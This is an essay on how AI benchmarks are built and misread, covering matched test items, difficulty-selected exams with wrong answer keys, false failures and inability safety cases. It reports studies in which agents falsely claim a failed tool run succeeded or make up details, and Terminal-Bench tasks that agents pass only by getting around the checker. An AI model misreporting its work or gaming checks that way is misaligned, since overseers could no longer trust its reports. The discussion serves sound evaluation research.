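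Some misunderstandings can't be told apart by the answers they produce. One pupil adds each column without carrying, counts the carries and writes the count at the front. Another writes each carry beside the next digit instead of adding it to that digit. According to Brown and colleagues, these two methods always give the same answers. To tell them apart, a teacher would have to watch the pupils work or ask them what they were doing.

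You can often do something similar with AI agents by reading the log. Suppose the engineer with the password problem plants a 24-character password on the first machine, and a second password for something else. If the harness cuts text off after 16 characters, the agent will type the first 16. If the agent mixes up passwords, it will type the second one. If it has lost the password and is guessing, it will probably type something that was never on the machine. A 12-character password with no second password nearby would be a poor item, because neither the harness fault nor the mix-up would cause a failure.

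### Where do the suspicions come from?

Brown and VanLehn wanted to predict pupils' errors as well as collect them. They removed a step from the correct procedure and worked out what a pupil might do without it.

If the missing step is reducing the next column, the pupil never gets stuck and makes the same mistakes as Pupil B. If the rule for borrowing is missing, the pupil gets stuck at 3 − 7 and has to improvise. The pupil might swap the digits, as Pupil A does, write 0, or abandon the problem. Brown and VanLehn had seen pupils do all of these.

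Their theory also predicted some errors that nobody had observed, such as adding the two digits whenever the pupil should have borrowed. It predicted one error, working out only the units column, that they thought no pupil would ever make. They acknowledged that its account of missing steps was inadequate. You can use such a theory to list errors worth testing for, but you still have to find out which ones occur.

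Safety engineers have another way to produce such a list, called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the design of a system, such as a chemical plant, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part. For example, the team applies "reverse" to the flow in a pipe by asking what would happen if the liquid ran backwards.

Oliver Zendel and colleagues adapted this method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* (2015). Their model of the task follows light from its source, past the objects in the scene, into the camera and on to the software. Applying "more" to a light source suggests glare, and "no" suggests darkness. They compiled a checklist of more than 900 hazards and used it to check which hazards existing test images covered. They also tested six programs that judge distance by comparing the views from two cameras. The programs did worse than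 their average where the hazards occurred.

Zendel and others then built *WildDash* (2018), a benchmark of road scenes for driving software. They labelled the images for hazards such as blur, overexposure and a dirty windscreen, so developers could see how much each hazard reduced a program's performance.

This is much more useful than one average score, but the images aren't matched pairs. A photograph of a road in heavy rain may also show a different country, darker skies and fewer pedestrians. To show that the rain caused a failure, you would want the same scene with and without rain, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than on a road.

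### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Another place to look for likely errors is in a system's training data. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this with programs that judge whether one sentence implies another. The programs did well on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, but the researchers suspected them of using three shortcuts:

- **Word overlap.** Assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then imply "The doctor paid the actor".
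- **Subsequence.** Assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would then imply "The actor danced".
- **Constituent.** Assume that a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit within it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would then imply "The artist slept".

The researchers had good reason to suspect word overlap, because 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training data supported this shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. Always answering yes would be right on 89% of those pairs, so training on them would do little to teach a program anything better.

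HANS tests whether a model relies on any of three shortcuts. Each shortcut has five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template is used to generate 1,000 sentence pairs, for a total of 30,000. The half where the shortcut gives the right answer serve as controls.

They also tried to rule out other causes of failure. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, so that a program couldn't reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in the relevant constructions, so a program couldn't fail merely because a verb was unfamiliar.

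When the shortcuts gave the right answer, all four programs were right more than 90% of the time. When the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, the programs nearly always failed:

| Program | Ordinary MNLI test | Word overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

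DA, which ignores word order, averages 50% over all of HANS, the score you would expect from guessing. That average hides the fact that DA got nearly all of one half right and nearly all of the other half wrong, as you would expect if it used the shortcuts. A program that guessed would get about half of each group right.

McCoy and colleagues also tested people on some of the items. Crowdworkers got 76% right, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS was harder for people too. But they did about equally well when the correct answer was yes (75%) and when it was no (77%). Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%. Bad items alone therefore don't explain the programs' lopsided results.

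HANS doesn't rule out every rival cause. In every HANS pair, all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, so a program that output "yes" for any unfamiliar kind of sentence would produce nearly the same results as one that relied on word overlap. Adding pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the lawyer" could separate the two. The program that relied on overlap should output "no", because "lawyer" isn't in the first sentence, while the other should still output "yes".

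BERT's results also varied a lot within each shortcut, so it evidently didn't apply one crude rule to everything. It got 39% right when the first sentence joined two people with "and", but 0% when the second sentence swapped who did what to whom.

The researchers then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, none from HANS itself, to the training data. BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% in every group. This suggests that BERT had been capable of the task, but that MNLI had provided too little training signal for BERT to learn it.

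The improvement didn't always extend to new kinds of sentence. In one experiment, the researchers left passive sentences out of the training data when the correct answer was yes but kept them when it was no. BERT then got all the omitted kind wrong, perhaps because it had learned to answer no to every passive. On another group's sentences comparing two things, HANS-like training raised BERT's accuracy on misleading pairs from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long.

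The 2019 results are out of date because today's large language models learn from far more text than these four programs did and can now usually work out who paid whom. The design of HANS is still useful, because a builder can use the same kind of matched items to test for a different shortcut.

### Predicting errors from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the task that language models are trained on, which is mainly to predict the next word of internet text. They reasoned that a model would therefore do better when a task is common, when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely. This should hold even for tasks such as decoding a cipher, where the correct answer doesn't depend on likelihood.

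They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | What changed | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | Common or rare variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Reversing a list of words | Likely or unlikely answer | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding a simple cipher | Likely or unlikely answer | 51% | 13% |
| Encoding the same cipher | Likely or unlikely input | 21% | 11% |

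The researchers needed tasks on which the models made some mistakes, or they would have had nothing to compare. But they had a reason to expect each version to be easier or harder before they ran it, unlike the builders of a benchmark selected for difficulty.

One pair of items uses ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

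A model that sometimes shifted letters the wrong way would also get the common cipher right and the rare one wrong, however often it had seen each, because the alphabet has 26 letters and shifting by 13 gives the same result in either direction. But its wrong answers would look different from GPT-4's. The coded sentence begins with "Iqxx", which becomes "Well" if you shift it back by 12 and "Ucjj" if you shift it forward by 12. GPT-4 wrote a fluent English sentence, which is what you would expect if it favoured likely text over the correct letters. One example can't settle which cause is right, but you could check all the wrong answers in the same way.

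The arithmetic items avoid this problem. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is how you convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a calculation of no special importance, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

McCoy and colleagues left out of their analysis the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They thought next-word prediction mattered more because it makes up much more of training. Developers have since added a lot of reasoning training. When McCoy's group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in 2024, it did much better, especially on rare versions of tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was likely text. Current models are far stronger, and one that can write and run a short program can decode any shift cipher exactly. GPT-4's percentages therefore aren't a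 guide to what models can do in 2026, but running the same matched pairs on a new model would still show whether any gap remains.

### Tests that reward the shortcut

A benchmark builder may try to expose a shortcut by testing a system on data from somewhere new. Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo think many of these tests can't work. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), explains their argument with a medical example.

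Researchers trained a model to recognize collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. The model learned to use the tube as a clue. A model that relies on the tube may miss patients who haven't been treated yet, who most need a diagnosis.

In an invented example, one model bases its diagnosis only on whether the image shows a tube. Another uses only the lung and is right 80% of the time at every hospital. At the hospital that supplied the training images, the presence or absence of a tube matches the diagnosis in 90% of images. At a second hospital, it matches in 85%. At a third, half the patients have a collapsed lung, but nobody has a tube yet.

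| Where the images come from | Model that looks for the tube | Model that looks at the lung |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 90% | 80% |
| Second hospital | 85% | 80% |
| Third hospital, before treatment | 50% | 80% |

The second hospital provides new data, but it can't expose the problem. The tube model's score falls a little but is still the higher of the two, so choosing a model by this test would mean choosing the wrong one. The third hospital provides a valid test, which requires the misleading clue to be so unreliable in the test data that a model does better by ignoring it.

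Salaudeen and Koyejo also describe a warning sign that a test doesn't meet this condition. If you plot many models' scores on familiar data against their scores on new data, the points often lie along a rising line, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". But if relying on the misleading clue raises a model's score on the familiar data and lowers it on the new data, the points shouldn't line up so neatly. Salaudeen and Koyejo therefore conclude that a benchmark with this pattern is unsuitable for testing whether models resist misleading clues. Some researchers find the pattern reassuring, since it means that improving a model on familiar data also improves it elsewhere.

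The researchers found the pattern in many datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections. They also found that misleading clues were a problem in Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments from news sites. According to Stanford HAI, they advise against averaging results across datasets, because this could hide the result of one valid test among those of several that can't detect the problem.

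I would be more cautious about the reverse conclusion.

Points can also scatter because the new images are mislabeled or too few, so scatter doesn't prove that a test is valid. It is safer to check the condition directly by working out how a system that used only the misleading clue would score.

HANS can distinguish a program that relies on word overlap from one that ignores it. On the pairs where overlap misleads, the program that relies on it would score zero, while the other could get everything right. The program that relies on overlap would probably score well on the ordinary MNLI test, assuming the test pairs resemble the training data.

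### What a balanced design can't show

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) use some of these methods to test what current AI agents report after one of their tools fails. For example, if a test program crashes before it finishes, the agent shouldn't say that the tests passed.

The researchers give each model a request and a record of a tool that has already failed, and the model only has to write a reply. This separates unsupported claims of success from other faults, such as choosing the wrong tool or giving up too early, which is hard to do in many agent benchmarks. The researchers also write down what evidence the model would have needed to claim success, so that an unsupported claim is easy to recognize.

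The 100 tasks combine five kinds of failure with five kinds of request, with four tasks for each combination. The failures are a page or record the agent can't retrieve, a missing attachment, a program that fails to run, a refusal of permission, and out-of-date information. One kind of request is neutral, and the others mention an expected answer, stress urgency, force a choice, or ask the agent to conceal the failure.

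Zhu and colleagues ran six models on every task under three sets of instructions, twice each, and had people judge all 3,600 replies:

| Result | Ordinary instructions | Told to be open about failures | Required to fill in a form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Made up details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Gave a useful reply | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The form had four fields, for the status of the task, the evidence, any limitation and the next action. Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34% of its replies under ordinary instructions, 3% when told to be open and none with the form. Telling Nemotron Super 3 to be open only reduced its rate from 26.5% to 20.5%, but the form reduced it to 2%.

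This comparison is well controlled, because every model did the same 100 tasks under all three sets of instructions. But it doesn't show why the form worked, because the form changed the wording, the rules and the layout of the reply together. The researchers say that separating these would take a factorial experiment.

The comparison between kinds of request is weaker. Among the first three models tested, requests that forced a choice led to false claims of success 85% of the time under ordinary instructions. The rate was close to zero for neutral requests, urgent ones and those that mentioned an expected answer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of this difference may come from the tasks, because the forced-choice requests belong to different tasks from the neutral ones. To test the effect of wording, they would need to write all five versions of each request, just as the teacher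 changed one digit and kept the rest of the problem the same.

The benchmark also has no tasks in which the tool works. An agent that reported every tool call as a failure would not falsely claim success on any of the 100 tasks, and it could still earn credit for useful replies by suggesting what to do next. The form might therefore be making agents more honest or making them report failure too readily. These two effects would produce different replies when a tool succeeds, so the researchers could distinguish them by pairing each failure with a matching task in which the tool works, such as the same test program running to the end and passing.

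## Is it enough to make a test so hard that every system fails?

Matched items take a long time to write, and you need some idea of what is wrong with a system before you start. A difficulty-selected benchmark is much easier to make, because you keep whatever current systems fail, and the results can be useful. But you can't tell from a low score why a system failed, and selecting for difficulty also tends to collect false failures, which are caused by the test, its scoring or its environment rather than by the ability being tested.

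### Writing questions until a model gets them wrong

An early large example is *Adversarial NLI* (2020) by Yixin Nie, Adina Williams and colleagues. It uses the same task as HANS, judging whether one piece of text implies another. A paid writer saw a short passage and a target answer, such as "contradicts", and wrote a sentence that fit that answer. A model then gave its own answer. If the model was wrong and other people confirmed that the writer was right, the item went into the collection. The researchers ran three rounds, with a stronger model each time.

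The first round's test set contained only items that had fooled the BERT model the writers faced, so that model got every item wrong. In the later rounds the writers faced a group of models, which also scored below the one in three expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign that the writers had found weaknesses common to that type of model.

When test items are chosen because a model failed them, its score of zero is very weak evidence of how it compares with other models. Suppose models A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and you keep only the 300 that A got wrong. A now scores zero. If B's mistakes are independent of A's, B still scores about 70%, though the two models did equally well on the full set.

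In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Jason Phang and colleagues filtered existing test data against 18 models and found that the ranking of models could depend heavily on which model was used for the filtering. The filtering also tended to keep items on which human labellers had disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed answers.

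Samuel Bowman and George Dahl raised another objection in 2021. If a test leaves out everything that current models can do, it won't show whether the next model has lost one of those abilities.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts around the world submitted questions, which the organizers tried on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. The paper gives two versions of the rule for multiple-choice questions. One required the models to do worse on average than guessing, and the other allowed one model to answer correctly, in case it had made a lucky guess.

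The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers, who helped choose the final set. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores at release were "partially by design".

Scores have since risen a long way:

| System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, early 2025 | about 3% | Helped to filter the questions |
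| o1, early 2025 | under 10% | Helped to filter the questions |
| Gemini 3 Pro, early 2026 | 40.4% | Text-only questions |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 56.8% | No tools |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 64.7% | Web search, code and other tools |
| Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | 55.5% | An older model answered questions that Fable 5 refused |

The Gemini score comes from *HLE-Verified*, by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026). The two Mythos Preview scores come from a summary, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, of Anthropic's report on the model. The last score comes from the *Humanity's Last Exam* results page by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

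These don't all measure the same thing. When Mythos Preview had web access, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model read the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had looked up the answers. Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong.

Safety filters can also make a system fail questions it might be able to answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions, and that its standing fell considerably on tests that counted refusals as failures. Counting them that way is misleading if you want to know how much chemistry the model knows, but reasonable if you are a chemist deciding whether to pay for it, because you didn't get an answer.

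### How wrong answers get through the filter

The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam told reviewers that they didn't have to check a question's full explanation if this would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, published *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*. It had found published evidence that directly conflicted with 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions.

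One question was about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Only a few atoms of it have ever existed, and chemists predict that it would be a solid. A model that answered radon would have been marked wrong, and the question would have looked difficult.

Phan and colleagues ran their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, so some of the dispute is about how to count disagreement. They estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% across the whole exam. Scale AI had also offered rewards to people who reported serious errors.

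A filter like this probably raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A sound question gets through only if it is hard, but one with a wrong key almost always gets through, because models are marked wrong even when they answer correctly. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, and that the models failed 90% of those. Then 3,150 of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, or 24%, would have had a wrong key. The real shares are unknown, and some attempts were probably versions of the same question.

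The problem also grows as models improve. Suppose 15% of the final 2,500 answer keys are wrong, or 375, and no model matches a wrong key. A model that scores 10% fails 2,250 questions, and about 17% of those failures are due to wrong keys. A model that scores 60% fails only 1,000, and the share rises to 37.5%. So the failures of stronger models, which interest researchers most, are less informative.

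Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba, tried to fix the exam. Outside experts checked each question, several models attempted it eight times, and internal reviewers made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and corrected 1,143, though some only needed a better explanation. They couldn't settle the other 689.

One of the corrected questions was about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up language models in which one model proposes words and another accepts or rejects them. Test-takers had to say how often the second model would accept the first one's proposals if the two were identical. According to the answer key, it would sometimes reject them, because the processor may use different routines for the two models' calculations and get slightly different numbers. In theory it would accept every proposal, so a test-taker that reasoned correctly would have been marked wrong.

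After Zhai and colleagues made their corrections, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43% on the text-only questions overall, and from 14% to 52% on those where they had changed the question or the answer. On the changed questions, Gemini 3 Pro had outscored GPT-5.2 by 19% to 14% before the corrections, but afterward it trailed by 49% to 52%.

The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain, because models helped to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, which may have biased the new answers towards what models tend to say. However, experts made the final decisions, and a mistake like the one about speculative decoding isn't a matter of taste.

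### The case for making it hard anyway

The best argument for difficulty selection is that it doesn't require a theory. Adversarial NLI beat BERT without a model of how BERT worked. In discussing how to build programs, Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that trying things can reveal failures that no theory predicted.

Hard benchmarks also leave room for progress. By the time Humanity's Last Exam came out, leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, so MMLU could barely distinguish them. A hard problem also gives researchers a goal, as Sussman's three blocks once did, and they can set such a goal long before they understand how to reach it.

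ARC-AGI-3 is a good example of such a goal. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by experimenting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and frontier models scored under 1%. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the worst problem with Humanity's Last Exam, because a game that people can finish isn't broken, at least for people.

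The low scores didn't last long. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize verified the perfect score.

The same model missed the other 29.7 points on the standard setup, but its lower score there can't show that the remaining games were beyond it under all conditions. The adapted setup might have helped in two different ways. It may have removed an obstacle unrelated to learning a game, such as losing track of earlier moves because of how the software stored them. The missing points would then be false failures if the test is meant to measure the model's ability to learn games. Or the adapted setup may have done some of the model's work for it, for instance by organizing what it had discovered.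 In that case, the standard setup exposed a real weakness that better software made up for.

The two scores alone aren't enough to settle this. You would have to add the changes one at a time, preferably with several models, to see which of them matters. Mowshowitz also reports, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on a different one, so only the 70.3% allows a comparison under the same conditions. Even that comparison doesn't show which model learns games better if the standard setup happens to suit one of them.

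### The tasks that no agent passed

Terminal-Bench tests agents on practical jobs at a computer's command line. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines how informative failure on such a task is. The researchers reviewed the records behind the benchmark's third version, which covered 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs, and found 125 tasks that no agent had passed honestly.

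Each task came with a solution by its author and a program to check the result. The researchers looked at what happened when someone ran the author's solution, when someone submitted nothing, and when an agent had instructions to pass by any means available. They then sorted the tasks by the first of these faults that applied:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's own solution fails | 14 |
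| Infrastructure problems account for at least half the failures | 8 |
| An agent can pass, but only by getting around the checker | 4 |
| Too little evidence that anyone can solve the task | 21 |
| None of the above, and the author's solution passes | 78 |

For example, the tasks pipeline-tied-weights and iron-codex both have a pass rate of zero. Agents failed pipeline-tied-weights on all 18 attempts, but each time the infrastructure broke down before they had done any real work. They failed iron-codex on all 33 attempts, but the task author's solution worked, and a typical failed run produced about 275,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

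The evidence shows faults in 26 of the 125 tasks and is missing for another 21, so it would be wrong to conclude that all 47 were broken. These shares don't describe the finished benchmark, because the records include proposals that reviewers turned down. The remaining 78 tasks are also less certain to be sound than they seem, since the records contain only one run of the author's solution for 53 of them.

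A low pass rate didn't help reviewers to spot bad proposals either. Agents passed 17% of the time on proposals that reviewers rejected as ambiguous, and 18% on those they rejected as broken or unreliable, which is about what you might see on a good hard task. (A language model assigned these reasons from the review discussions, so the categories are rough.)

In *Good Benchmarks* (2026), Ivan Bercovich, who worked on the audit, explains how authors come to write such tasks. They often start with instructions that work, and then "the author removes tokens until it fails." The agent now has to guess something the author knows. Other authors demand a fiddly output format, so an agent fails for putting a dollar sign in front of a number.

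Bercovich's main advice is to check that agents fail at the part of the task its author said would be hard. If a task is supposed to be hard because it requires tracing a subtle bug, but every agent gives up while installing the software, then either the task or the claim about it has to change. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues didn't require this check for their 78 surviving tasks. A working solution shows that a task is possible, but agents may still be failing at a routine step before they reach the hard part.

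Bercovich also finds it suspicious when many agents give the same wrong answer. A pupil's wrong answer was useful to Brown and VanLehn because they could work out beforehand which bug would produce it. But if nobody predicted the agents' shared answer, the instructions may be ambiguous, or the agents may be right.

### Failures on websites and desktops

False failures can occur even without selecting for difficulty. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 recorded failures from five public benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Two language models judged every run from its screenshots and log, and two groups of people judged 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

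They concluded that 122 of the 150 cases were genuine failures. In 16 others the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result, in 7 the task was broken, and 5 remained unclear. Broken tasks therefore made up 4.7% of the cases. Together with the wrongly rejected results, they bring the share of wrong verdicts to 15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 22%.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Wrongly rejected | Broken task |
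|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

The kinds of fault reflect how each benchmark works. AssistantBench runs agents on the live web, where an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another. WebArena compares answers with stored text, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. One OSWorld task required agents to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery.

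The samples for single benchmarks are too small to rank them. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts out of 24, which would not be very surprising even if the true rate were 10%. The judgments were also difficult. The two groups of people agreed on about 86% of the runs they both saw, though these runs were deliberately chosen to be harder than average. Without the screenshots, one language model found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Outsiders can't do this kind of check if a benchmark's builders publish only scores.

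Most of the failures were real, though. In 36 of the 122, the main problem was that the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen still showed "No Results".

### Puzzles with no solution

A builder with a clear way to control difficulty can still run into the same trouble. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made each one steadily larger. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. The models also wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles, even though they had room for more. Many readers took this as proof that such models don't really reason.

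In one of the puzzles, Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen objected that long lists wouldn't fit within the models' output limit. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote one.

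The token limit can't explain all the failures. The models were already failing with ten disks, which take 1,023 moves. At perhaps ten tokens a move, that is about 10,000 tokens, and the models could use up to 64,000.

However, a longer list of moves also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete the puzzle with 5 disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, with 7 disks (127 moves) 28% of the time, and with 10 disks (1,023 moves) about once in 30,000 attempts. Its accuracy on whole puzzles would collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. This wouldn't explain the shorter reasoning, so it isn't a full answer to Apple either.

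The more embarrassing charge concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. For the larger versions, the Apple researchers used a boat that holds three, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. Some testers set impossible tasks on purpose, but these researchers counted every attempt as a failure, so a model that correctly replied that the puzzle had no solution would have scored zero.

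Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes of its own, but it was right about the boat. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models solved versions of River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. They still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve the puzzle in stages.

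So one of the disputed failures was largely false and the other was at least partly real, but they looked much the same on Apple's graphs. The River Crossing results also suggest that the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. A hundred pairs with a roomy boat may only require repeating a simple routine, whereas one of the models Apple tested failed with three pairs and a boat for two. The models in this dispute are long out of date, but people can make the same mistake when testing new ones.

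### Side demands

Asking for a thousand moves instead of a program adds what psychologists call a task demand, a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. Small children may fail a reasoning test because they don't understand the question or can't keep all of it in mind. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in AI.

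Removing a side demand, one unrelated to the skill being tested, is different from making a test easier. Larger numbers make the arithmetic in a test harder, while turning the sums into stories about apples adds a reading test and leaves the arithmetic unchanged.

Hu and Frank tested each of four abilities in two ways on 13 openly available models. The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). To test grammar, they asked a model which of two sentences was more correct, and they also measured which sentence the model assigned the higher probability, a much less demanding test. For problems about number patterns, they compared having the model write out the answer with having it choose among options.

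The models generally did better with fewer side demands, and the smaller models usually gained the most. The link between model size and this gain was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. The exception was the ability tested with trick questions, such as finding the price of a coat when a chair costs $10 more and the two together cost $13. (The coat costs $1.50, not $3.) The researchers also tested one model on two of the abilities at ten stages of its training, and the gain was larger at the earlier stages.

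These small models had not been trained to follow instructions, so it is not very surprising that they handled questions badly. Current models rarely have that problem, but they have trouble with long outputs, unfamiliar tools and strict formats, and the same logic applies. If a weak system and a strong one both have an ability, but only the strong one can handle the format, the test will wrongly show a difference in that ability.

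Selecting for difficulty makes this worse, because it keeps any question that systems fail, whether the sum is hard or the story about apples is confusing. Someone has to decide what the test is for. An office manager may want an agent that can both read the story and do the sum, in which case reading is part of the job.

### Separating false failures from real ones

A few checks can deal with the common kinds of false failure, though no single check will find every kind and none can eliminate the Duhem problem. Suppose the engineer with the practice networks finds that the agent failed on 48 of the 50 networks that involve a password.

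1. **Run a known solution.** The engineer breaks into each network by hand, using only what the agent had, and repeats this a few times. On 6 of the 48 networks, it turns out that the second machine was down. For an exam question, the equivalent is to have experts answer it without seeing the key.
2. **Test the scorer.** It should reject an empty attempt and accept an unusual but successful one. On 4 more networks the agent did get in, by a route that the scorer didn't recognize.
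3. **Find where the run broke down.** On another 10 networks, the agent never opened the file with the password. These failures are real, but they have a different cause.
4. **Change the suspected obstacle and nothing else.** On the remaining 28, the engineer puts the password in the instructions and runs the agent again. If it now gets in, losing the password was probably the problem. If it still fails, something else is wrong on the second machine.

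The fourth check needs care because a hint can also solve the hard part for the agent. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues suggest giving hints in small steps, decided in advance, and keeping everything else fixed, though they haven't yet run the experiment. Bercovich recommends adding whatever fact the author and reviewer are arguing about. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was only testing whether the agent knew that fact. Hints can also test the scorer. If you tell an agent exactly which method to use and it still fails, the scorer may accept only its author's answer.

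Some cases will stay unclear, and the engineer should report them as unclear instead of counting each as half a failure. The engineer should also run the same checks on some of the agent's successes, because if only failures are checked, every correction raises the score. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they couldn't say how often the benchmarks had wrongly passed an agent.

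## When is failure the result the testers hope for?

A false failure on an inability test makes a system look safer than it is, rather than worse as on most benchmarks, and the developer may release the system as a result.

As with inability tests, success is a bad sign on tests that are impossible by design. Their builders change an ordinary task so that a system can pass only by cheating.

### From a failed test to a claim about safety

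Companies in industries such as nuclear power and aviation write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965.

The simplest safety case for an AI system is an inability argument. As *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains it, the developer claims that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through such an argument for cyberattacks:

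1. List the ways the system could contribute to serious harm. Each one names an attacker, a method and a target.
2. Evaluate at least the easiest ones, which demand the least skill. A system that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.
3. Choose test tasks that stand in for the real activity, such as puzzles in which the player must break into a practice computer.
4. Measure how people of different skill levels do on those tasks, and set a threshold. The claim might be that the system can't raise a beginner to the level of an apprentice.
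5. Run the tests, and show that the testers brought out as much of the system's ability as a real attacker could.

Goemans and colleagues also want developers to write down "defeaters", meaning ways in which the argument could fail. One is that a developer in a hurry to release a product may choose tasks that its system happens to be bad at. A benchmark whose tasks were selected for difficulty would make this easier.

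### Which step should the tests cover?

A harmful project usually has many steps. Testers can rarely cover them all, so they look for a step that is both necessary and hard to replace.

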